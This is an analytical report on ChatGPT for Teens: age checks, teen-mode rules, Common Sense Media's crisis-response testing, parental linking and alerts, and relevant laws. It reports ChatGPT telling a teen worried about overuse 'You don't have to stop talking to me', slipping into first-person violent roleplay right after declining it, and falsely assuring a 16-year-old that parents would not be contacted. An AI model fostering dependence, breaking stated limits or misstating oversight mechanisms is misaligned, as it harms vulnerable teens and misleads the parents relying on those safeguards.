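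Cryptography can in principle remove that problem too. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks a person's date of birth once and puts a digitally signed record on their phone. When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof instead of the record. This is a mathematical demonstration that the phone holds a validly signed record with a birthdate at least 18 years ago. The developer can check the proof but learns neither the date nor the name. In a well-designed system, two services cannot tell that their proofs came from the same person, and the issuing body does not learn where the person used them.

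A child could still pass by borrowing a parent's unlocked phone, as with an app-store signal. These proofs also depend on someone having checked a real date of birth. The Australian trial concluded that a facial estimate is not currently suitable for a reusable digital credential, partly because there is no standard way to record the threshold and the confidence behind it. People without documents therefore could not use the most private method and would have to keep taking selfies.

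The groups with the fewest identity documents therefore depend on facial estimation, and the evidence of its accuracy is among the weakest for Indigenous Australians. The Australian trial also tested a system from Needemand that classifies people as children or adults from their hand movements, so they don't have to show their face. It did well at detecting minors in schools, but the method is much newer than facial estimation, and the trial's evaluators considered it best suited to simple age checks.

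A higher threshold leaves more adults unable to prove their age. Suppose that 100 people aged 22 dispute a flag and that 10% have no document or will not show one. At the illustration's error rates, 37 fail the selfie check with a threshold of 21, and about 4 of them have no other way to prove their age. With a threshold of 25, 84 fail and about 8 have no other way. Claude has no teen mode that those 8 could use instead, so Anthropic has more reason than OpenAI to choose a lower threshold.

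## What changes when an account is treated as a teenager's

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI added features to its teen mode for stated and suspected minors, and named the mode ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI calls it "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools, settings and protections, and offers it on free and paid personal plans, not as a separate app like YouTube Kids. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* that the launch was global and would reach more users over the following weeks. Some of the announced features took more than four weeks to arrive, and Common Sense Media found that OpenAI did not tell parents when each one went live.

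### How the teen version is built

*GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for the models that entered ChatGPT on 6 August, says that OpenAI trains them on additional safety data for teenagers. When a user is believed to be under 18, the model should refuse romantic roleplay, avoid encouraging age-restricted challenges, and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It should also be stricter than with adults about sexual content, eating disorders, graphic violence and age-restricted goods. The model presumably gets the user's age group from a standing instruction that OpenAI adds to the conversation, but OpenAI does not describe this step.

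OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a newer model, released on 3 September. OpenAI made the under-18 rules part of this model's post-training, when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI expects the model to apply the rules more consistently as a result.

OpenAI also places protections outside the model that can stop a bad reply before it reaches the user. These include classifiers, which need a definition of harmful content. When OpenAI released teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that outside developers can run themselves, it acknowledged that writing such definitions is one of developers' biggest challenges. For example, a wrestler who wants to make weight and a teenager with an eating disorder may ask the same question word for word, and the definition has to determine how ChatGPT should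 handle it.

The part of this system that users can see is a setting. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* lists what the setting covers:

- gore and graphic violence
- viral challenges that could lead to risky behaviour
- roleplay that is sexual, romantic or violent
- material that promotes unhealthy diets, body shaming or extreme ideals of beauty

The setting is on by default for teenagers, and they cannot turn it off. A parent with a linked account may be able to, but the teenager's account still differs from an adult's because the model's training and other limits continue to apply. Adults can turn the setting on for themselves. OpenAI says the setting makes unsuitable replies less likely but does not guarantee that every reply will be appropriate.

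The remaining changes are to the interface. New teenage users see five introductory pop-ups, and ChatGPT suggests things to study and shows a reminder to check for private information before some image uploads. OpenAI sets similar defaults for teenagers in other products. Its web browser, Atlas, hides explicit links from their search results, and its video app, Sora, turns off infinite scroll and does not recommend their accounts to adults.

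According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI treats teenagers' data almost exactly like adults' data. It trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless the teenager or a parent opts out, and a later request to delete a conversation affects only future training.

### The under-18 rules

The rules for the model come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. They commit OpenAI to putting teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults, and setting clear expectations. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, drugs and body image, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teenager is in imminent danger,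 it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

An update in August 2026 added detail on how the model should talk about itself. In the passages that Common Sense Media quotes, the model should take extra care not to start calling itself the user's friend or to suggest that it has "personal feelings for a U18 user". It should not claim to be conscious, imply that it has a body, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if the roleplay is not graphic.

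In its launch announcement, OpenAI summarised the update as banning romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence and any suggestion that ChatGPT is conscious or has feelings. This is broader than the quoted rule, which mentions only feelings for the user. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old its favourite colour arguably breaks the announced standard but not the rule. Both wordings leave room for judgement about a friendship started by the teenager rather than the model.

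The argument for such rules is that teenagers learn from friends who get tired, disagree and let them down, while a chatbot is always available and pleasant. An isolated teenager may therefore find the chatbot easier to turn to and get less practice with people. However, a model that corrects every friendly remark could seem cold or patronising, which would conflict with OpenAI's commitment not to condescend. OpenAI also lets teenagers adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, a commentary that Common Sense Media published at the launch, Torney and Radesky argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about its nature.

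### Homework, breaks and advertising

Study Mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, answers homework questions with hints, guiding questions and checks on the student's understanding. In teen mode, ChatGPT shows a reminder when a user seems to want a finished assignment and suggests Study Mode instead. Teenagers and parents with linked accounts can choose hours during which new chats start in Study Mode.

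Common Sense Media tested these features with 40 homework requests on an account registered to a 13-year-old and 40 on one registered to a 17-year-old. The tasks were a problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a history writing assignment. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. With Study Mode on, a pop-up with several options, including "Show me the answer", appeared in 43% of replies to the younger account and 90% of replies to the older one. Study Mode had started differently on the two accounts, so the gap may not be due to age.

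Testers who did not choose the answer usually got real tutoring. OpenAI describes the pop-up as giving teenagers agency over how they learn. The test shows that a student who wants the finished work can get it, but it cannot show how many students would accept the suggestion to study. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but its announcement gives no figures. Torney and Radesky also found a fault in the teaching material. In one of OpenAI's sample visualisations, about the ideal gas law, moving the sliders did not change the variables as the law requires.

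Break reminders are rarer than parents might expect from the announcement. In nearly 2,000 prompts on teen accounts, Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none during three-hour sessions spread over several chats. By OpenAI's figures, users recognised as teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so most would never see a reminder. That would be reasonable if reminders reached the few heavy users, but they apparently reach only those who stay in one long chat.

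OpenAI has said that it does not currently show advertisements to teenagers, and Common Sense Media saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But ChatGPT often recommended products to these accounts, with photographs, prices and links to buy them. Common Sense Media found the advertising promise only in help articles, not in the legal documents, so OpenAI could presumably change the policy without changing its terms. Settings for personalised advertising and marketing were on by default when the testers created the accounts.

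### Replies to teenagers in crisis

Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts, so it could compare results from before and after the launch. It ran about half of its more than 4,000 prompts between 13 July and 17 August and the other half between 25 August and 28 September, using the same kinds of accounts and the same testing plan.

The most detailed comparison concerns mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts in advance and judged that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers sent these prompts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained.

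| Content of the reply to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question to the user | Nearly all | 13% |

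If the prompts were a random sample and each reply were independent, chance could shift most of these results by up to about 9 percentage points between the two rounds. The fall in replies with any resource, from 77% to 74%, is about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. The falls in hotlines and named professionals are only just larger than chance would explain. Questions nearly disappeared, a change far too large to be due to chance. The testers used the same prompts in both rounds, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this rough estimate.

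The change in hotline referrals varied widely by subject. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis. On suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, it fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% of replies contained some resource in both rounds. On substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. No reply about eating disorders named a hotline in either round, but more of them pointed to other help after the launch. A hotline is not always the best advice. For example, a 13-year-old whose period has stopped after weight loss needs a doctor. But the psychiatrists judged that all 201 prompts warranted some kind of help, and about a quarter of the replies offered none, though many of those suggested telling an adult.

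ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although none of the 30 warranted one. Common Sense Media is concerned that teenagers who constantly see such referrals will stop reading them.

Many of the lost questions were safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint or had chest pain. A clinician would ask the same things, since the answers determine how urgent the situation is. Without these questions, ChatGPT has less information for its next reply, though losing them is not equivalent to losing a filter, because a teenager can ignore a question.

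The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice in the replies sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. In conversations about disordered eating, for example, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old persona hide her behaviour from her mother, recognised physical danger signs, and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or advice on restricting food.

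Other failures seem to have come from parts of the product that do not adjust to the conversation. Well into an exchange about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two versions of a reply as feedback on a new model. During an exchange about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. ChatGPT also agreed to remove a disclosure of possible psychosis from its memory after the tester said it had been a joke, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

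### Whether the teen mode caused the change

Common Sense Media warns that any change in the underlying model between the two rounds could explain the differences. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 6 August, in the middle of the first round, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of the second. Each set of results may therefore come from several models.

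Some of the differences seem to come from the new models. Common Sense Media found that replies after the launch were about half as long as before. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol already gave replies about a fifth shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, averaging 1,514 characters compared with 1,922. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's system card reports a statistically significant decline in the share of messages that followed policy, from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These simulations were not specific to teenagers, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. Still, given these results, one would expect crisis replies to get worse between July and September with or without a teen mode.

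Common Sense Media's figures show that crisis replies got worse on several measures even with the new mode, but they don't show that the mode was the cause. The cause matters for judging the design of ChatGPT for Teens, but it makes little difference to a family, because a teenager gets whatever the model and the mode produce together.

All the test accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the helplines ChatGPT offers vary by country, so hotline rates may differ elsewhere. Common Sense Media did not measure how often its scorers agreed. It also did not test voice conversations, group chats or the settings for tone and style, so Torney and Radesky's concern about a customisable warm voice remains open.

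Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains how a product with many good answers can still get the worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The organisation combines the severity of each harm with its likelihood and does not average the results. A harm in the most severe category leads to the worst rating, or to "High Risk" if the harm is "unlikely", the lowest of five likelihood levels. The minimum standard for recognising a clear crisis is 95%. ChatGPT fell short of it on suicide and self-harm, on disordered eating, and on psychosis and mania. A product that reached 90% would also have fallen short, so the rating alone does not show how far a chatbot is from the standard.

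Common Sense Media's testing institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, but says it alone controls its findings. Such funding seems more likely to soften a verdict than to harden one, except perhaps when a funder competes with the company under review. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors, and Common Sense Media made corrections where it agreed. The objection it records from OpenAI is about how long a parent's account must be linked before alerts work, which does not affect the results on ChatGPT's replies.

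### Romance, violence and friendship

In testing, ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt both before and after the launch, stating the limit and changing the subject. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was generally suitable for teenagers. It was less reliable when a tester treated it as a partner without using openly romantic language, and it sometimes acted as one.

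ChatGPT followed the rule against violent roleplay less reliably. In one exchange it declined to act out a scene with a weapon, then began narrating it in the first person in the next sentence. In another it promised to keep a scene of a shooting non-graphic, then wrote it from a parent's point of view. The updated Model Spec forbids first-person violent roleplay for under-18s even when it is not graphic, so ChatGPT was wrong to imply that a non-graphic scene was allowed.

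Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT still presented itself as a friend by running 168 prompts on a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch. Most replies were functionally the same in both rounds, and several matched almost word for word. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and described curiosity as its "closest equivalent to a hobby". When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester used ChatGPT, it said "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both July and September.

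Common Sense Media also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me", because they imply that ChatGPT has mental states. This is a strict reading, since many adults would say the same to a distressed child out of habit, and the child might find replies without such phrases harder to accept. The sentence about not having to stop is harder to defend, because it discourages a teenager from acting on the concern of real friends. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

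Timing may partly explain the lack of change. The system card for GPT-5.6, published less than two weeks before the launch, still refers to the Model Spec of December 2025, so OpenAI may have trained those models before it wrote the new rules. A model does not follow a new rule until its developer trains it to or adds an instruction. If timing is the reason, models that OpenAI trained later should give better replies, and running the same 168 prompts on them would be an easy way to check.

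### One mode for ages 13 to 17

Common Sense Media detected no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds in ChatGPT's language, complexity or the subjects it would discuss. OpenAI's principles cover 13- to 17-year-olds as one group. OpenAI could hardly adapt replies to a teenager's exact age when an account enters teen mode through age prediction, because the system estimates only whether the user is under 18. But OpenAI has a birthdate for teenagers who state their age, and could adapt replies for them.

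Reading level is one thing that would be fairly easy to adjust for teenagers. Common Sense Media scored the replies to identical mental-health prompts with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate the US school grade a reader needs. The average rose from grade 8.1 before the launch to 9.7 after it, and the share of replies at ninth-grade level or above rose from 35% to 64%. An American 13-year-old is usually in seventh or eighth grade, so the typical reply went from about right to too hard, even though it became much shorter. Medical terms, such as those in a reference to electrolytes and heart rhythm, account for some of the increase.

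Subject matter is a harder case because a 17-year-old about to leave home has a better claim to frank information about alcohol or sex than a 13-year-old. A standard strict enough for the younger user will seem patronising to the older one and give them a reason to claim to be 18. The American Psychological Association advised developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users", which may mean minors in general or the youngest of them. But separate standards for younger and older teenagers would make OpenAI rely more on the birthdates that users enter, and a 13-year-old could claim to be 17 as easily as 18.

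### OpenAI's own evaluations

OpenAI published its first evaluations specific to under-18s in the GPT-5.6 system card. The evaluations cover six categories and use some of the most difficult examples from real use, including attempts to get around the rules. The table compares the August model with the last version of its predecessor, and higher scores are better.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
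|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods, services and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI warns that the scores do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use, because it chose difficult examples. It also says the differences between these models are not statistically significant. If that is true of the eating-disorder scores, where the gain is 17 points, the test set must be small, probably fewer than 50 examples. Parents therefore cannot conclude much from a change of one or two points in the other rows.

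The test behind the self-harm score of 0.987 probably measures something different from Common Sense Media's test, which found that about one reply in eight on suicide and self-harm offered no resource. OpenAI's related evaluations check replies for content that the company's policies forbid, and a reply can pass such a test without mentioning a hotline. Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT rarely said anything directly dangerous on the subject. OpenAI has not published the comparable figure, a rate of missed referrals for teenagers.

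The two sources agree more closely on emotional reliance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor only in this category, which is also the closest to the friend-like replies that hardly changed between Common Sense Media's two rounds.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of an evaluation run with the under-18 protections in place. The largest gains were on eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. Common Sense Media's second round of testing overlapped with Astra's first weeks, but the accounts may have used several models, so its results can't confirm or refute the improvement. Outside testers would need to run the same prompts on a known model to check it.

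### What Google, Meta and Character.AI restrict

Google's approach is the closest to OpenAI's, since it also gives minors its ordinary chatbot with added filters. The main difference between its versions for under-13s and teenagers is that a parent controls the one for under-13s. In 2025, Common Sense Media criticized Gemini for distinguishing too little between ages, and the same criticism applies to ChatGPT for Teens. But Gemini's replies did make clear to children that it was not a friend. It may have done better on this point than ChatGPT for Teens did a year later, although the two assessments used different tests and the models have changed since.

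Meta and Character.AI each withdrew a feature from minors. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, and steered them towards other formats, such as stories and videos. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

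Removing a feature is easier to enforce than a rule about tone. A model told not to sound like a friend may still do so in any reply, and it takes hundreds of prompts to find out how often. Outsiders can check in a minute whether a teenager's account can open a character. But teenagers who used the characters harmlessly, for instance to write fiction, lose them too, and some will claim to be adults to get them back.

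Meta's solution is also less complete than Character.AI's, because a user can ask Meta AI, a general assistant, to play a character. Whether Meta AI refuses, or agrees and moves into friendship or romance, depends on the same kind of training and filters that OpenAI uses.

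## Parental permission, linked accounts and alerts

OpenAI's terms require every user under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's sign-up process does not check for it. In a lawsuit against the company, Oregon's attorney general makes a similar claim about sign-ups before August 2026 (Nair, 2026, *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety*). In practice, the teenager vouches for the permission, much as users do for a birthdate they type in, and nobody asks the parent.

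Google's Family Link requires a parent to act before a child's first conversation with Gemini, but American teenagers can use a personal account without a parent's permission.

To check permission, OpenAI would have to contact an adult and confirm that they are the teenager's parent. Some teenagers would presumably claim to be adults to avoid this step, as some do when the minimum age is 18. OpenAI instead lets parents who want to be involved connect to the teenager's existing account.

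### How a parent links to a teenager's account

The parent and the teenager each need a ChatGPT account. Either can send an invitation by email or text message, and the accounts link when the other accepts, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* (December 2026). The steps it lists do not include proof that the adult is the teenager's parent. Texas, by contrast, requires app stores to verify an adult's legal authority over a child.

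A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If the parents live apart, only one of them can change the settings or receive alerts.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, but the parent immediately loses control of the settings and stops receiving alerts. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, which could happen too early if the teenager gave a false birthdate at sign-up. The parent gets a notice, but can restore the link only by sending a new invitation, which the teenager may decline.

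Under Family Link, a child below Google's age limit cannot leave in this way. Meta's supervision tools on Instagram are closer to OpenAI's, since the parent connects to the teenager's existing account and the teenager has to agree. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' one-to-one chats with its AI characters. It later decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters. Character.AI had introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

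A parent who manages a 12-year-old's account can insist on supervision, but that would be harder to justify for a 17-year-old. Letting teenagers end supervision gives them some protection against a controlling parent, but it also lets them end it when they are hiding a serious problem.

### What a parent can set and what stays private

The table lists the main settings on a linked ChatGPT account as of December 2026. The teenager can see them but cannot change them while the accounts are linked.

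| Setting | What the parent can do | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Hours | Block ChatGPT at chosen times | Off |
| Study Hours | Make new chats start in Study Mode at chosen times | Off |
| Study Mode | Make new chats start in Study Mode at any time | Off |
| Saved memories | Stop ChatGPT from using stored details about the teenager | On where available |
| Use of conversations for training | Stop OpenAI from using them to improve its models | On |
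| Voice and image generation | Remove either feature | On |
| Health | Disconnect health data and delete the synced copy | On where available |
| Reduced sensitive content | Turn the filter off | On |

Apart from the content filter, linking a parent's account changes little about a teenager's use of ChatGPT unless the parent adjusts the settings. ChatGPT stays available all night, and OpenAI can train its models on the conversations. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns for a safer internet for children, objects to this kind of design in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026). He would build in a time limit that parents can change, so that teenagers are protected even if their parents don't set one.

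When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, teenagers got the content filter by linking their accounts to a parent's. Every teenager's account now has the filter, so linking no longer adds this protection, but it may let a parent turn it off.

Some changes apply only to new conversations. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, an evaluation for the Family Online Safety Institute, Zhu tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account and also found delays in enforcement.

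During Study Hours, a teenager can leave Study Mode and switch back to ordinary ChatGPT, which parents may not expect. When Common Sense Media's testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI confirmed it intends this flexibility, which it chose after consulting education experts and teenagers. The choice is defensible, since a 17-year-old who has finished studying may want help with something else, but the name "Study Hours" suggests a firmer limit. Quiet Hours block ChatGPT, but Common Sense Media found a way around them too, and has asked OpenAI to make both schedules binding.

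Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations, watch what the teenager is doing or see health data the teenager has connected. This does not change in an emergency. Alerts never include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript.

### How many families use the link

OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of teenagers with a linked account. Geo News' article on the company's first report on teen use covers time spent, study tools and break reminders, but gives no figure for linked accounts.

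Experience with other parental controls suggests that the share is low. Torney and Radesky argue that such controls do not help most families, because people do not understand them or do not adopt them. Golin adds that companies deliberately make them hard to find and use. In a Cybersafety Research Center test cited by Engadget, 51 of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube did not work as described or were difficult to use. None of this evidence covers ChatGPT, and parents may be more worried about it and so more willing to make the effort.

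Low adoption of linked accounts limits what better detection can achieve. If 1,000 teenagers discussed a serious danger with ChatGPT, 100 of them had linked accounts, and the system detected 80% of such conversations, it would alert 80 parents. Perfect detection would add 20 alerts, while doubling linked accounts would add 80.

The system also doesn't cover teenagers whom ChatGPT treats as adults. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, during which the user gets some added protections, but weaker ones than in teen mode. This may explain why Common Sense Media's adult-registered accounts had not switched to teen mode after seven days.

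### How an alert is meant to work

Automated systems look for signs that a teenager may be in danger, and trained reviewers examine the cases they flag. If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt.

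OpenAI's alerts to parents first covered self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for accounts it bans over violent activity, but excluded fiction, gaming, news discussion and general anger, according to an update in its *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of its original announcement. It added alerts about disordered eating on 10 September. OpenAI is also gradually introducing notices for conversations it ends, or accounts it suspends, over concerns about violence.

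The message briefly describes the type of concern and may add sources of support. In its September 2025 plan, OpenAI also said it might contact the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. If a teenager's account is not linked to a parent's, no parent receives a message. When Engadget asked what OpenAI would do about harmful prompts concerning eating disorders on such accounts, the company did not specify any action.

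The one-hour target is ambitious for a service with so many users. Golin wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out that teenagers in different countries talk about distress differently, so reviewers would need to work quickly and understand many cultures.

### The test on linked accounts

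Common Sense Media had tested the alerts in November 2025, when they took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive and sometimes never came. In 2026 it looked for the point at which the system responds. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent's account received an alert.

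Alerts did arrive during the organisation's wider testing, on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

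Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time may be no better protected than a new user.

OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and updated a help article to mention the delay. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), a spokesperson said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

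The dispute depends largely on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, a number that neither side has given. Suppose the system catches half of such conversations and its misses are independent. The chance of no alerts would be 1 in 64 if six accounts had been linked for long enough, but 1 in 4 if only two had, and in that case the test would provide little evidence of how well alerts work. By saying "bulk" and "may", OpenAI leaves open the possibility that some of the failures were valid.

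The inference about history is weaker than the finding that no alerts came. The two accounts that produced alerts were on paid plans and had presumably been linked for weeks, while the new accounts were free and recently linked. Any of these differences could explain the result. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, and any conversations they had before 10 September could not have triggered an alert on that subject. The alerts that arrived after the launch met OpenAI's target for speed.

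Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links accounts because of something alarming that evening may get no alerts until the next day. Parents had little reason to expect this before the help article changed. The two alerts after the launch did not give the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them when testers continued with the same subjects. Common Sense Media wants alerts to include the time and more detail. It also reports that some AI mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of similar disclosures, although those apps are smaller and more specialised.

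### Whether a parent should know

The case for alerts is strongest where parents are part of the treatment. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for adolescent eating disorders relies on parents to help restore the young person's weight. Fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever having received treatment for it, so an alert might lead to treatment. ChatGPT's replies also matter, because they do not always direct users to help.

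False alarms are the most predictable drawback. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert a parent when there is no danger, and considers this better than staying silent. Suppose that a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1,000 of them disclose a serious danger in a given week. If the automated system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, it will flag 900 teenagers who disclosed a danger and about 5,000 who did not.

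| | Real cases | False alarms | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the automated system | 900 | About 5,000 | 15% |
| Left after human review | 810 | About 500 | 62% |

The second row assumes that reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real cases. Without reviewers, about five out of six alerts would be wrong, and parents might soon stop taking them seriously. But the reviewers would have to judge more than 800 cases a day, and the time they take would delay alerts about real cases.

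Review also reduces teenagers' privacy, because OpenAI's employees may have read the conversation behind an alert, even though the alert reveals little to the parent. A teenager who knows this may say less, unlink the account or move to another chatbot, and would then lose whatever help ChatGPT gives. ChatGPT can also mislead teenagers about alerts. In one exchange on a linked account with alerts on, it assured a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents. OpenAI's staff, not the chatbot, would send the alert, but a 16-year-old is unlikely to make that distinction.

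An alert can do the most harm when the parent is part of the danger. One of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's test lived with an abusive father, so an alert on that account might have made things worse, yet Common Sense Media counted the lack of one as a failure. Withholding the transcript reduces the risk, but the term "self-harm" alone may be enough for a violent parent to start an interrogation. The teenager can refuse to link accounts, but such a parent may insist, and will be notified if the teenager later unlinks them. Fitzsimmons-Craft acknowledges that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem, but still considers family involvement the best option.

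Golin would test alerts on a smaller group first and measure whether teenagers end up better off, as well as whether the system flags the right conversations. This seems right, because even an accurate alert can lead to trouble at home. OpenAI has not published such a study.

ChatGPT already lets adults aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) choose one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide, through an optional feature called Trusted Contact. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises human review of every notice and says it tries to finish the review in under an hour. It could similarly let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for cases where a parent is the problem. It would then have to decide when to contact that person instead of the parent, probably from a few messages that it cannot verify.

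## Laws, regulators and lawsuits

OpenAI has so far decided for itself which accounts to put into teen mode and when to alert a parent. A California law will limit some of those decisions in 2027, and ten American states are suing the company, partly over how it has made them. The table lists the main rules and bills relevant to age limits for chatbots.

| Rule | Age | Duty concerning age | Maximum penalty | Status |
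|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 18 | None; extra duties apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | 18 | Determine each user's age, or protect everyone as a child | $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 for intent; private suits for actual harm | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
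| New York, S 9051 | 18 | No companion chatbots for minors | $25,000 per violation | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |
| United States, GUARD Act | 18 | Verify users' ages | Criminal penalties, with fines of up to $100,000 in the original bill | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate in June 2026 |
| Australia, industry codes | 18 | Check age before a chatbot provides sexual or self-harm material | A$49.5 million | In force since 9 March 2026 |
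| UK, Online Safety Act | 18 | "Highly effective" checks for pornography and some other harmful material | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In force since July 2025, but covers only some chatbots |
| EU, AI Act | None fixed | None; bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Ban in force since February 2025 |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | 14 | Parental consent below 14; no set method of checking | GDPR fines where personal data is involved | In force since October 2025 |

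### California's duty to find out

SB 243 was California's first law on companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to cover most general chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user. Every operator must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Operators that know a user is a minor must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take breaks, and take steps against sexually explicit material. The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) allows anyone injured by a violation to sue.

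The law firm ZwillGen says the weak point of SB 243 is that it does not explain when an operator "knows" a user's age. As with COPPA, a company that avoids finding out users' ages can be better placed than one that checks.

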